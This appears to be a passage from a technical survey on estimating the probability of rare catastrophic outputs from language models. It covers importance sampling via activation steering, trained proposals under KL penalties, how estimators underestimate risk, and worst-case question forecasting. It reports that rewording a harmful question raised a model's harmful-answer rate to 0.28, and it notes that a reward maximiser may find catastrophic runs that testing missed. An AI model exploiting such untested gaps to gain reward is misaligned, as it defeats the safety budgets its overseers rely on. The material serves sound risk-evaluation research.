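One way to reduce the number is to split a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If six successive stages each have a probability of one in ten given the stage before, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million, and each stage is easy to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses such a chain, choosing the intermediate stages as it goes. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their sampling effort towards unfinished texts that look more likely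 to end in the event, judging by the model's internal representations. Both approaches need some measure of progress towards the event, which may not exist for a disaster that comes without warning signs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different policy, the proposal, under which the event is more common. It then weights each run by its probability under β divided by its probability under the proposal. The weighted average has the right expected value as long as the proposal can produce every version of the event that β can.

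Angell and colleagues build their proposals by activation steering. They take the difference between a model's average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it as the model generates text, which makes harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, so about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

Testing a model on one answer per question can miss harmful answers that it gives only rarely. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful questions once each, always choosing its most likely next token, and gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

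Yang and colleagues reach much rarer events by training the proposal. Their objective raises a smooth stand-in for the event and subtracts a penalty on KL(proposal||base), so it has the same form as KL-penalised fine-tuning with the rare event as the goal. They split the KL exactly:

KL = single-event KL + q · KL(inside the event) + (1 − q) · KL(outside it)

The last two terms compare the proposal with the base model conditional on whether the event happened. The worst-case policy makes both terms zero, so the budget calculation above uses only the first term. This policy is also a very good proposal for importance sampling, because every run that contains the event has the same weight.

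The researchers tested the method on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular token within the next 10 to 50 tokens. For these, the researchers could get precise reference probabilities by adding up the probability the model assigned to the token at each step, even in texts where it never appeared.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, estimates from 128 samples of a trained proposal had a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. If an estimate were too low by that factor, the worst-case risk would be roughly twice as high under the KL budget in the table and 15 times as high under the ratio limit. A developer could allow for such an error by raising the estimate before setting the budget.

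The method did less well when the event required three different words in any order. With training included, it took at best one-eleventh as much computation as plain sampling, and for the more common of these events it took more. The researchers also say that reference probabilities for realistic failures are not yet precise enough to test an estimator against.

### Errors in the dangerous direction

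Overestimating the event's probability makes the budget smaller than necessary, but underestimating it makes the guarantee false. Importance sampling tends to underestimate when the proposal distribution covers only some of the ways the event can happen. The weights can look well behaved even when whole groups of catastrophic runs are missing from the sample. A reward maximiser may later find one of those groups, especially if the runs in it earn high reward.

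Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a random input makes a small transformer rank a given token first, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. A developer who accepted that estimate would treat a rare event as impossible, and any finite KL budget would then appear safe.

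The paper also tests an older method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which treats parts of the network's activations as independent and tends to overestimate the event's probability. The paper's own method splits the event into stages and is usually less biased. But the older method can perform better under a heavy penalty for underestimates, which is the relevant penalty for anyone setting a safety budget.

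### Which inputs does p cover?

A language model's chance of a catastrophe also depends on what people ask it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but it was 0.28 for the rewording most likely to get one. The researchers' 10,000 plain samples per question are plenty to check the larger estimate but far too few to confirm the smaller one.

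This affects which p to use. If the budget is an average over ordinary use, p is an average over the questions people will ask. If the budget must hold for every sequence of observations, as in the constraint that Cohen and colleagues analyse, a guarantee for every question must use the p of the worst question. With p at 0.28, no budget can keep the risk to one in 10,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to estimate how likely the worst question in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method measures the probability p that each test question produces the behaviour and transforms it to −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest values against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high, and extends the line to forecast the highest value among more questions.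 When the method used 900 questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all of Jones and colleagues' tests, the worst-question forecast underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution. The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption. Long conversations can also break it, because the model's replies influence what people ask next.

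A developer with a good estimator could also apply it to π after training, and so replace the worst-case ceiling with a direct estimate of the risk. This is probably the better use of such methods for any catastrophe that the developer can define and a judge can recognise. But it gives no information about catastrophes that nobody thought to test for, which are a large part of the reason for keeping π close to β.
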